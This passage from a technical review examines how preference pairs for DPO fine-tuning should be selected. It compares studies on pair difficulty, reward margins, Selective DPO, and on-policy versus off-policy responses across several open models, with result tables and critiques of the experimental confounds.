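If Qwen did as well with Llama's selection as with its own, the method would give a good general-purpose quality score, even though it uses a language model to compute it. Someone could then run it once and publish the selected pairs for everyone to use. If each model did clearly better with its own selection, the best choice of pairs would depend on the model, as the middle version of the dependence view holds.

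Even this would not establish that the same pairs help one model and harm the other. Testing that would require separating the pairs that both models keep from those that only one keeps. If the selections overlapped no more than chance would predict, each model would have about 11,300 pairs that the other had dropped. One could add each of these two groups to the shared pairs and train both models on each mixture. If the strongest version of the claim is correct, each group would improve the model that selected it and worsen the other, compared with training on the shared pairs alone.

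Results from related methods don't settle the question. *Data-DPO* (2026) selects examples for a particular target model by combining that model's preferences with an external quality score and a measure of diversity. On Vision-Flan, a dataset of image instructions, it beat random selection at every budget, even with a different quality scorer. *DavIR*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, scores instruction data by how much fine-tuning reduces a model's loss on each example, and it improved both LLaMA and Gemma models using 6% of the Alpaca dataset. Both methods use information from the model being trained, but a good universal quality score would also beat random selection and could work for two model families. To test whether the selected data is better in general or only for a particular model, each model would have to be trained on the data selected for the other.

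## Do stronger models benefit from harder pairs?

A strong model may learn something from comparing two translations from Japanese into Filipino, while a model that barely knows either language may learn nothing useful. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that, in general, preference pairs vary in difficulty and those that exceed a model's capacity make it worse. If so, deciding which pairs to keep requires knowing roughly how capable the model is.

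### Two measures of difficulty

The first measure is how long a model takes to get a pair right. Gao and colleagues define the learned step of a pair $d$ as the training step after which its implicit reward margin stays above 0.4:

$$\text{LS}(d) = \min\{\,s : m_{\theta_t}(d) > 0.4 \ \text{ for all } t > s\,\},$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ steps. The pair itself is not in the training data, so the model can only get it right by generalising from other pairs.

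Finding the learned step means testing the model after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole dataset. The cheaper measure is validation loss, the DPO loss on a pair for a model $\hat\theta$ that trained on other pairs:

$$\text{VL}(d) = -\log\sigma\big(m_{\hat\theta}(d)\big).$$

A loss above 0.69 means that the model, trained on the rest of the dataset, favors the rejected response. The two measures rank pairs very similarly, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.94 for each of four models.

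To test whether a pair's difficulty depends on the model, Gao and colleagues trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each on ten different subsets of UltraFeedback. They tracked the same 300 test pairs across all 40 runs. The models learned the pairs in a similar order every time, so a good part of a pair's difficulty does not depend on the model.

A pair's difficulty may still depend on the rest of the dataset. A pair has a low validation loss if training on the other pairs teaches the model the same preference. All 40 runs drew on UltraFeedback, so a pair that was hard in these runs could be easy for a model trained on a dataset with many similar pairs.

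### Hard pairs lower the win rate

Gao and colleagues then trained Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, UltraFeedback and a cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla. They used all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easiest to hardest, or only the easiest pairs in random order (50% of UltraFeedback, 60% of the Argilla set). They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to AlpacaEval's prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

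In the sorted runs, performance fell when training reached the hard pairs. The easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs reduced the win rate by 9.4% overall. (Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, dropped pairs from both ends of their rankings.)

### Are the hardest pairs too hard, or wrong?

The hard pairs might be mislabelled, since a pair with a reversed label also has a high validation loss. Gao and colleagues tested this explanation and two others on Mistral-7B with the Argilla data.

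In the first test, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance fell just as before. This rules out the possibility that nearly all of those labels were wrong, but many still could have been. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would make 70% wrong, so training should go no better. A more targeted test on UltraFeedback reversed only the labels that didn't match a reward model's ranking. That raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. These gains are small, so wrong labels don't seem to be the main problem, unless the reward model missed most of them.

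The second test checked whether the model was forgetting what it learned from easy pairs as it moved to hard ones. Each batch included some randomly chosen pairs, but this didn't help. A sudden change of material is therefore an unlikely cause, though the hard pairs could still teach a different style from the rest.

In the third test, raising or lowering the learning rate neither reduced nor delayed the fall, so a badly chosen learning rate is not the cause either.

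The printed examples suggest that pairs can be difficult for at least two reasons. Around the 60th percentile, where Mistral's performance starts to decline, the examples have correct labels but demanding tasks, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. These examples fit the idea that the model's capacity is limited. Gao and colleagues concede that some labels at the very end of the ranking are probably wrong. In one of the three hardest pairs, the user asks for a short text to be punctuated, but the response labeled as preferred rambles about a ferry route, and the rejected one is the punctuated text.

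One of the three hardest pairs also contradicts the three easiest. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response is baby talk full of giggles, but in this hard pair a similarly gushing response is marked as *better* than a plain "Yes." A model of any size that has learned to avoid this style will have a high loss on the hard pair, and that pair would not necessarily be more useful for training a bigger model.

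### The best share of data rises with model size

The main evidence for a capacity limit comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, ordered from easiest to hardest. They plotted the win rate against the share of data used, fitted a parabola, and took its peak as the best share. The peak was at 63.7% of the data for the 3B model, 71.2% for the 7B model and 81.3% for the 14B model.

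Taken literally, this is the strongest kind of dependence on the model. The pairs between the 64th and 81st percentiles, about 1,200 of them, would lower the 3B model's win rate and raise the 14B model's. But the ranking of pairs by difficulty changes little with model size, so someone could publish a single ranking and let each user choose where to cut it off.

Gao and colleagues also tested one direction of the swap that Zhang and colleagues left out, training a 7B model on pairs ordered by their difficulty for a 3B model. This gave a moderate benefit, slightly smaller than ordering the pairs by their difficulty for the 7B model itself. The fixed-quality view would predict most of this result, but the small difference between the two orderings favours the dependence view.

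The capacity experiment is weak evidence for a general law. It covers one model family and one small dataset, and with only three model sizes, the results would increase with size by chance one time in six. Ten runs per size make chance a less likely explanation, but there are two further problems.

Training length is one confound. A model trained on the first 81% of the sorted pairs has taken more steps than one trained on the first 64%, as well as seeing harder pairs. At the batch size of 64 that Gao and colleagues used elsewhere on this dataset, the difference is only about 19 steps out of 109.

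The other problem is that a fitted parabola can have a peak where the data have none. Suppose a model's win rate rises quickly and then levels off, following $1-e^{-kt}$, where $t$ is the share of data used. This curve never falls, yet the best-fitting parabola peaks at 69% when $k$ is 7 and at 85% when $k$ is 3. Two models that differ only in how fast they learn would therefore appear to have different capacity limits. The parabola is probably not the whole explanation, because the real runs in the earlier experiments did get worse on hard pairs, and changing Mistral's learning rate didn't delay the fall. But it makes the exact percentages hard to trust. A better test would train separate 3B and 14B models with and without the disputed 1,200 pairs, for the same number of steps.

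### Other evidence on capacity

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, using hard prompts instead of hard pairs. They had a model write ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and counted a prompt as hard if a reward model gave those responses a low average score. They then paired the best and worst of five responses from the same model and ran DPO on either the hardest quarter of prompts or an equal number of easier ones. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the last column averaged over three runs.

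| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.10 | 24.23 | 29.53 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63 | 25.96 | 28.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 34.31 | 34.76 |

Hard prompts are clearly worse than easier ones for the first two models but not for the third. Tulu and Llama-Instruct are the same size, so capacity in this sense depends on a model's training as well as its number of parameters. But even the strongest model doesn't gain more from hard prompts than from easier ones.

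As with pairs, largely the same prompts are hard for different models. The difficulty rankings of prompts for Tulu and Llama have a correlation of about 0.68. The hardest quarter for each model contains roughly 15,000 prompts, and the two quarters share more than 9,000, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance.

Each model trained on its own responses, so the three models saw different data. A stronger model writes better answers to hard prompts, which makes its chosen responses better. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters most. However, Xiao and colleagues tried to improve Tulu's chosen responses to hard prompts by sampling more candidates or taking answers from a 70B model, and neither method produced an overall gain.

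An experiment by Deng and colleagues also fits the capacity idea, although they designed it for another purpose. They selected about a tenth of the preference data without using the model to be trained. Training on this subset instead of the full data raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct but by only 0.2 for the 14B version. The raw win rates rose by 5.5 and 2.9 points, respectively. The pairs left out of the subset apparently hurt the larger model less, though this is again a single comparison within the Qwen family.

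### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues turned their findings into a selection method, Selective DPO:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each half with DPO. Repeat with two more random splits, which gives six models.
2. Compute each pair's validation loss with the three models that did not train on it, and average the results.
3. Rank the pairs by this average, keep the easiest ones, and train the original SFT model on them from easiest to hardest.

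They kept 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs. The results below are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SFT only | 8.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
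| Llama-3-8B, SFT only | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

These gains are large for a method that changes only the data. Some of the gain comes from longer answers, since the raw win rates rise by 16.4 and 9.8 points but the length-controlled ones rise by 12.0 and 6.7. Gao and colleagues also took the DPO results from an earlier paper. They chose the 50% cut-off after seeing how models did on the same AlpacaEval prompts, although with a different judge.

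Despite its gains, Selective DPO hurts math performance, because many of the pairs it drops involve math. Mistral scores 40.7 on GSM8K after SFT and 30.4 after ordinary DPO, but only 14.5 after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raises the score to 28.6. Part of the loss comes from formatting, because the model often gives the right answer conversationally and the test requires a fixed format. Even so, a pair that is too hard to help on one benchmark can be worth keeping for another.

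### Small margins or large ones?

Validation loss falls as the margin rises, so Selective DPO keeps the pairs with the largest held-out margins. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They compute margins with a Llama-3 model that has already had preference training, then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, including negative ones.

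With Tulu-3-8B-SFT as that model, the selection beat random selection on all four datasets tested, by 0.9 to 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 18.41%, compared with 17.53% for random pairs and 18.44% for the full dataset.

Qi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that pairs with small margins get more weight in the DPO gradient. But that weight depends on the margin under the model being trained, and the margins they use come from another model. When Tulu's training starts, every pair has equal weight.

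Deng and colleagues compared pairs with large, near-zero and negative margins. They trained a Llama-3.2-3B model on 2,000 random pairs to obtain implicit margins, used a separate reward model to obtain external margins, and ran DPO on 2,000 pairs of each kind. The figures are win rates judged by GPT-4. TL;DR is a set of summaries of Reddit posts.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
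|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Implicit margin: largest | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| External margin: largest | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External margin: near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| External margin: most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Both margins combined | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
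| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Pairs with near-zero implicit margins do somewhat worse than random pairs, and pairs with negative margins do far worse. Both groups count as difficult when pairs are ranked by validation loss, so the negative pairs may cause much of the harm attributed to difficult pairs. Pairs with large implicit margins also do worse than random ones on TL;DR.

The combined method converts each margin into a probability that the label is right, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and merges them:

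$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

Two moderately confident scores of 0.8 combine to give 0.94, but if either score is zero, the result is zero. The method therefore favours pairs on which the reward model and the small language model agree.

Deng and colleagues also found that models learn negative pairs as fast as positive ones when they train on them directly. This is consistent with the claim that such pairs are difficult, because the learned step measures how well a model can predict a pair from other pairs. A pair that conflicts with the rest of the dataset will do badly on that measure and still be easy to learn from similar pairs. Conflict with the rest of the data therefore explains the difficulty of these pairs better than a lack of model capacity does.

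### Where the disagreement comes from

The dispute is partly about what "difficulty" means. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* defines it as a small gap between the ratings of the two responses in the dataset. In that paper, Llama-3-8B performed better after DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with large gaps than after DPO on 5,000 with small gaps. Gao and colleagues instead divided pairs into easy, medium and hard by validation loss. The GPT-4 rating gaps overlapped heavily between these groups, so a small rating gap does not reliably indicate a high validation loss. Deng and colleagues likewise found only a weak correlation between external and implicit margins.

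The amount of data could matter too. In a simulation, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares two sets of scores that rank the responses identically, one of which is evenly spaced and has wider margins. Learning is more accurate with the wider margins, but the advantage shrinks as the data grow. Large margins should therefore help most when there is little data. Qi and colleagues keep only 10% of their data and still succeed with small margins, so the amount of data can't explain their result.

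The results of Qi and colleagues and Deng and colleagues still conflict. Both studies use UltraFeedback, small budgets, DPO and implicit margins from a Llama model, yet the pairs with the lowest margins do slightly better than random in Qi and colleagues and far worse in Deng and colleagues. Deng and colleagues trained their scoring model on UltraFeedback itself, so a negative margin means that a pair contradicts the other labels. Qi and colleagues used a scoring model trained on other preference data, so a low margin may reflect a mismatch between that model's preferences and UltraFeedback's labels. The studies also trained different models, an 8B Tulu in Qi and colleagues and a 3B Llama in Deng and colleagues. A larger model might tolerate more hard pairs, but this seems unlikely to turn such a large loss into a gain.

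The evaluations are not comparable either. Before any DPO, Tulu-3-8B-SFT has a length-controlled win rate of 2.57% according to Qi and colleagues and 18.10% according to Xiao and colleagues. Qi and colleagues report beating a method that they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but they describe it as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty. That is not Selective DPO, so the result does not show that small margins beat easy pairs. Training the same model separately on each selection, and evaluating with the same judge, would do much to settle the question.

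### Combining the two margins

The score in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, which favours a large external margin and a small implicit one, offers a reconciliation. At the RLHF optimum the two margins are equal, so the difference between them measures how much the model still has to learn from the pair:

$$M_{AP} = |r_w - r_l| - |\hat m|,$$

where $\hat m$ is the policy's implicit margin. Since DPO margins all start at zero, the method substitutes $\beta$ times the difference in average log-probability per token between the two responses. This $\hat m$ shows which response the model already prefers before any preference training.

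That removes much of the apparent contradiction with Deng and colleagues. They compute the implicit margin from a model that has already had some preference training, so a large positive value means that the pair is consistent with the rest of the data. Here, a small value means that the starting model does not strongly favor either response, and a pair can easily have both properties.

The absolute values keep the method from giving high scores to mislabeled pairs. In one example, the reward model scores a wrong answer 6.2 above the right one, while the policy scores the right one 5.5 higher. Without absolute values, the pair's score would be $6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7$, nearly seven times the average. With them, it is $6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7$, below the average of about 1.3. However, the method also passes over correctly labeled pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong, and the policy might learn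 the most from those.

Training on the top 40% of pairs by this score beat training on a random 40% for both models in the main test. The gains for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were 2.5 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.7 points on Arena-Hard. The gains for Gemma-2-9B-it were 6.2 and 7.1 points. Selecting by either margin alone also helped, but less.

$\beta$ determines how much the policy's own preferences affect the ranking. When $\beta$ is near zero, the ranking depends only on the reward model and is the same for every policy. When it is very large, the ranking depends only on the policy. The paper leaves $\beta$ to be tuned. Llama and Gemma were also trained on separate datasets, each built from responses sampled for that model, so the experiment can't show whether they would need different selections from the same pairs.

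## Should the responses come from the model being trained?

In several of the experiments so far, each model trained on pairs of its own responses, which are called on-policy responses. Many developers create such pairs by having the model write a few answers to each prompt, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. The responses in a public dataset such as UltraFeedback are off-policy because other models wrote them.

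On-policy responses, which are written by the model being trained, may not always be best, because a model that writes poor answers may learn more from better ones written by other models. If they were always best, no single published dataset could be best for every model. Each model would need its own, and a new one once training had changed it enough.

### What a model can learn from its own answers

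The main argument for on-policy responses is that they contain the model's own mistakes. Suppose a model invents a source in 20% of its answers and writes gibberish in 0.001% of them. Halving the odds of an invented source lowers that rate to about 11%. Users wouldn't notice if the odds of gibberish were halved. Yet a dataset with rejected responses from much weaker models may contain a lot of gibberish.

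*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) measures the mismatch between preference pairs and a model that takes both images and text. Its score, called implicit preference strength, is large and negative when the mismatch is wide. Off-policy pairs averaged −58.5, while two on-policy sets averaged 12.4 and 45.6. The off-policy pairs were probably harder for the model to learn, but they aren't necessarily less useful, since a model may gain the most from pairs on which it is wrong.

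Simply using the model's own answers as rejected responses isn't enough. Pan and colleagues analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen responses are fixed and each rejected response is a random sample from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the average push from the rejected responses is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

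The pushes cancel because the probabilities always sum to one. What remains is roughly supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so the model learns little from its mistakes unless a labeller identifies them. In a test with the best UltraFeedback responses, this version of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning alone.

The main argument against on-policy responses is that a weak model rarely writes anything worth imitating. If it answers a prompt well 1% of the time, about 98% of pairs sampled from it will compare two poor answers. An off-policy dataset can put a good answer in every pair. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that fresh responses expose ranking errors that fixed comparisons can miss, but that training remains limited by what the model itself produces.

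### The 2024 case for on-policy data

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argued that on-policy sampling helps most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. In their synthetic tasks, the reward depended only on a response's length. Models learned faster from the current policy's samples than from older ones when the shortest response was best, but it made little difference when the best length was the dataset's average. An on-policy version of DPO beat ordinary DPO on the first kind of task and roughly matched it on the second.

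They also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on more realistic preference data, using two other training methods instead of DPO. Fresher samples again worked better, but they didn't have to be perfectly fresh. In the shortest-response task, one method did better with two updates per batch of samples than with one, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did about as well with eight updates as with one.

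Length is an unusually easy target for on-policy learning. Almost any two answers differ in length, so even a model whose answers are all far too long can learn to write shorter ones by comparing them. A model that fails every attempt at a hard mathematics problem may have no similar difference to learn from. In most of these tasks, the offline data also resembled the reference model's own answers, so neither source contained expert responses.

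Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain mathematically why repeated sampling can help. They describe a sampling policy by its coverage of the ideal policy, a number that is larger when the samples carry less information about the ideal. Each update brings the model closer to the ideal, so its next batch of responses is more informative. Leaving out constants, the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ is

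$$C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ with on-policy DPO,} \qquad \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with samples from the starting model only,}$$

where $C$ is a worst-case coverage that depends on how far the starting model is from the ideal. For an error of 0.01, $C$ is multiplied by 4.6 in the first case and by 10,000 in the second.

The guarantee requires every batch to exceed a threshold set by $C$, which can grow exponentially with the distance from the ideal, so a weak model might need an impractically large first batch. The comparison is with a fixed set of the *starting model's* responses. Data from another language model may have better coverage, so the proof doesn't imply that a weak model should train on its own answers instead of UltraFeedback. Kim, Yun and colleagues also design a hybrid sampling method that converges in two rounds regardless of the starting model's coverage.

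### Two rounds of training on three models

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of data on models at different stages of development. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through RLHF, while Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had only had SFT on a set of conversations.

The off-policy data were the pairs in UltraFeedback-Binarized. For the on-policy data, each model wrote two answers to every prompt in the same dataset. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair, so the source of the labels can't explain a difference between them. Sun and colleagues trained each model for two rounds, in all four sequences of on-policy and off-policy data. Each round was one pass of DPO with $\beta$ at 0.01, and the second round used the model from the first as its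 reference model.

Before training, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 24.6% for Llama, 8.1% for Zephyr and 5.8% for Phi-2. The table shows how many points each model gained from a round of training on each kind of data.

| Starting point | Llama, off | Llama, on | Zephyr, off | Zephyr, on | Phi-2, off | Phi-2, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | +3.1 | +9.5 | +12.7 | +5.6 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
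| After an off-policy round | +0.1 | +12.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| After an on-policy round | +2.3 | +10.5 | +8.5 | +5.5 | +1.5 | +1.3 |

Llama always gained more from on-policy data, and Phi-2 from off-policy data. Zephyr gained more from off-policy data at first, but after one round of it, on-policy data worked much better. The best final results came from two on-policy rounds for Llama (44.5%), off-policy then on-policy for Zephyr (33.3%), and two off-policy rounds for Phi-2 (6.4%).

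Most of the differences in the Phi-2 results could be noise, because a win rate near 5% on 805 prompts has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. Phi-2 learned little from either kind of data.

In the first round, the off-policy columns show the effect of the same pairs on three models. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose about four times as much as Llama's, which is the weakest kind of dependence. The same pairs raised Zephyr's raw win rate from 4.3% to 20.0% and lowered Llama's from 24.5% to 22.9%. Llama's fall may only reflect the judge's preference for long answers, since its answers became 17% shorter and its length-controlled win rate rose.

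Each model wrote its own on-policy responses, so the data in the on-policy columns differs between models. On-policy sampling changes the quality, length and similarity of the responses as well as their source. Llama's on-policy pairs contain answers from a well-trained model, while Phi-2's contain answers from a weak one.

### Training Zephyr on Llama's answers

Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from the original Llama model, using the same prompts and labeller, to separate the effect of the responses' source from that of their other properties. These responses are off-policy for Zephyr, but each pair comes from a single model, as in on-policy data. The last column repeats Llama's own first-round results.

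| Training data | Zephyr, first round | Zephyr, after an off-policy round | Llama, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback pairs | +12.7 | +3.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama's responses | +5.4 | +8.6 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr's responses | +5.6 | +12.5 | not tested |

Sun and colleagues use this experiment to study Zephyr, but the first-round results also form a crossed test, because Zephyr and Llama were each trained separately on the two sources of data. The UltraFeedback pairs were better for Zephyr by 7.2 points, and Llama's responses were better for Llama by 6.3. These differences are much larger than those in the earlier reversals between models, and they support the middle version of the dependence view, in which the best data varies with the model. They don't support the strongest version, since both sources improved both models.

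In the first round, Zephyr gained almost exactly as much from Llama's responses as from its own. The variety of models that generated UltraFeedback's responses may have mattered more than whether Zephyr was one of them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* likewise found that pairs from only two generator models gave worse results.

To explain the change between rounds, Sun and colleagues conclude that Zephyr needed diversity first and quality later. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare a random Llama response with the chosen UltraFeedback response on 805 prompts, and Llama's responses had a length-controlled win rate of 58.8%. The data with the better answers therefore did worse in Zephyr's first round, which fits poorly with the finding by Pan and colleagues that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

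The diversity measure is the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives to the two responses in a pair, so it doesn't capture the range of content or styles across the whole dataset. It fluctuated widely during training on UltraFeedback and stayed near zero on Llama's responses. The first-round result could therefore mean that Llama's paired responses were too similar for Zephyr to learn much from them.

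Repeated data may also explain the reversal in the second round. Sun and colleagues used the full set of UltraFeedback prompts in each round and describe no split of the data. A second off-policy round therefore appears to have repeated the same pairs, while Llama's responses were new to Zephyr. UltraFeedback may have added only 3.0 points because Zephyr had already learned most of what it could from those pairs. Llama shows a similar pattern, gaining 3.1 or 2.3 points when the pairs were new and 0.1 when they were repeated.

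Repetition can't explain everything, because Zephyr's gain from Llama's responses rose from 5.4 to 8.6 points, although it hadn't been trained on those responses before in either case. But repetition could explain why the ranking changed. When Zephyr was first trained on the UltraFeedback pairs after an on-policy round, they added 8.5 points, about as much as Llama's responses did after an off-policy round. Using half of the UltraFeedback pairs in each round would have avoided the repetition.

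In the second round, Zephyr gained 3.9 points more from its own responses than from Llama's after correction for length. The raw win rates were nearly identical, at 36.9% and 37.0%, so the apparent benefit of on-policy sampling depends on that correction.

### Two stages and a rule for choosing data

From these results, Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model hasn't yet learned what the labeller likes, and it benefits from diverse off-policy data. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the model can already write answers that the labeller likes, and it benefits from high-quality data, which on-policy sampling can then provide.

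They also offer a boundary algorithm for deciding which stage a model is in:

1. Take a prompt with two off-policy responses and have the model write two of its own.
2. Have the preference model compare each on-policy response with each off-policy one, which gives four comparisons.
3. Add up the wins over many prompts, and train on whichever source has more.

Suppose there are three prompts with four comparisons each, and the model's responses win one, three and one of them. The boundary score is then $5/12 \approx 0.42$. A score below 0.5 means that the model is in the first stage and should train on the off-policy data. (The paper prints the formula the other way round in one caption, but only this version fits its algorithm and results.) Sun and colleagues used 2,000 prompts, so the original Zephyr's score of 0.40 corresponds to about 3,200 wins in 8,000 comparisons. They estimate that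 this takes 3.2% as much computation as one pass of DPO training.

The theory behind the algorithm starts from an ideal distribution of responses, $\pi_G$, defined by

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1\mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big).$$

The aim is to find which source of responses is closer to this ideal, measured by how often its probabilities rank responses in the same order as the preference model. If each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's, we can measure this by counting how often the preference model prefers each source's responses. The trained models gave their own responses the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. The same assumption is hard to check for UltraFeedback, because its responses come from a mixture of many models, and the mixture's probabilities can't easily be computed.

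Sun and colleagues tested the rule on two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, after SFT on the same conversations. These are the gains under DPO:

| Starting point | Qwen, off | Qwen, on | Pythia, off | Pythia, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model after SFT | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| After an off-policy round | +2.0 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| After an on-policy round | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +1.2 |

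The next table shows the boundary scores for all five models.

| Starting point | Llama | Zephyr | Phi-2 | Qwen | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| After an off-policy round | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| After an on-policy round | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The rule picks the better source in 14 of the 15 cases, and results with SLiC are broadly similar. Several of the 14 are weak evidence, because Pythia's win rate never exceeds 3% and its two options always differ by less than a percentage point. Among the cases where the options differ by more than two points, the rule is right in six out of seven.

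The exception is Zephyr after an on-policy round. Its score of 0.58 suggested that on-policy data would help more, but on-policy data added only 5.5 points, while off-policy data added 8.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which had a length-controlled win rate of 46% against UltraFeedback's.

The 46% is compatible with a score of 0.58 because it covers only comparisons with the chosen UltraFeedback responses, while the algorithm also counts wins over the rejected ones. For example, if Zephyr's responses beat the chosen ones 46% of the time and the rejected ones 70% of the time, their overall score would be 0.58. The 46% and the 0.58 aren't strictly comparable, though, because GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for the first and PairRM for the second. Because the quality of the chosen response matters so much, comparing only with chosen responses might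 be a better rule.

A simpler rule also fits all 15 cases. On-policy data worked better whenever the model's win rate was already above 20%, and off-policy data worked better whenever it was below 14%. These cut-offs were chosen after seeing the results, so the rule isn't reliable. But it shows that the experiments can't separate a model's "stage" from how good its answers already are. The models also differ in size and previous training, either of which could be responsible.

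Sun and colleagues point out that a model's stage also depends on the off-policy dataset and the preference model, so the same model can be in the first stage relative to one dataset and in the second relative to another. The practical advice is close to "train on whichever answers are better", but it has limits. In its first round, Zephyr gained less from Llama's answers than from UltraFeedback's, even though Llama's were better.

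### Adding a small share of on-policy data

A developer can combine responses from different sources in one dataset. Pan and colleagues added on-policy responses to 10% or 20% of their UltraFeedback pairs. For each selected prompt, they sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the one a reward model scored highest. If that response scored higher than the existing chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response.

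They tried this on a dataset with very good chosen responses and on one with weaker ones:

| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Very good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Very good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Weaker | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Weaker | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Weaker | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

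On-policy responses added nearly 5 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen responses were very good, but less than 2 when they were weaker. The smaller gain may be overstated. The weaker dataset's row with 0% on-policy responses matches the earlier results for chosen responses from the low tier, but the mean score the paper gives for that dataset is that of the medium tier, which reached 26.7. If the medium tier is the right baseline, the gains are only 1.0 and 0.7 points.

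The first gain is surprisingly large, since only about 4,000 of the 41,633 pairs changed and doubling that number brought no further improvement. However, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by about 2 points.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that models learn from their own mistakes. When the existing chosen response is very good, the best of the model's eight attempts will usually score lower and become the rejected response, so the pair contrasts the model's best attempt with a better answer. When the existing chosen response is weak, the model's answer will replace it more often. This should improve the chosen responses, yet the gain was smaller. The paper isn't entirely clear on this point, because elsewhere it describes all the on-policy responses as rejected and the chosen responses as unchanged. If that description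 is right, the whole gain comes from better-matched rejected responses.

Pan and colleagues didn't test larger shares of on-policy data, citing reports that relying heavily on it can make training unstable. They also used only one policy model, so the best share could be different for other models.

### A multilingual test from 2026

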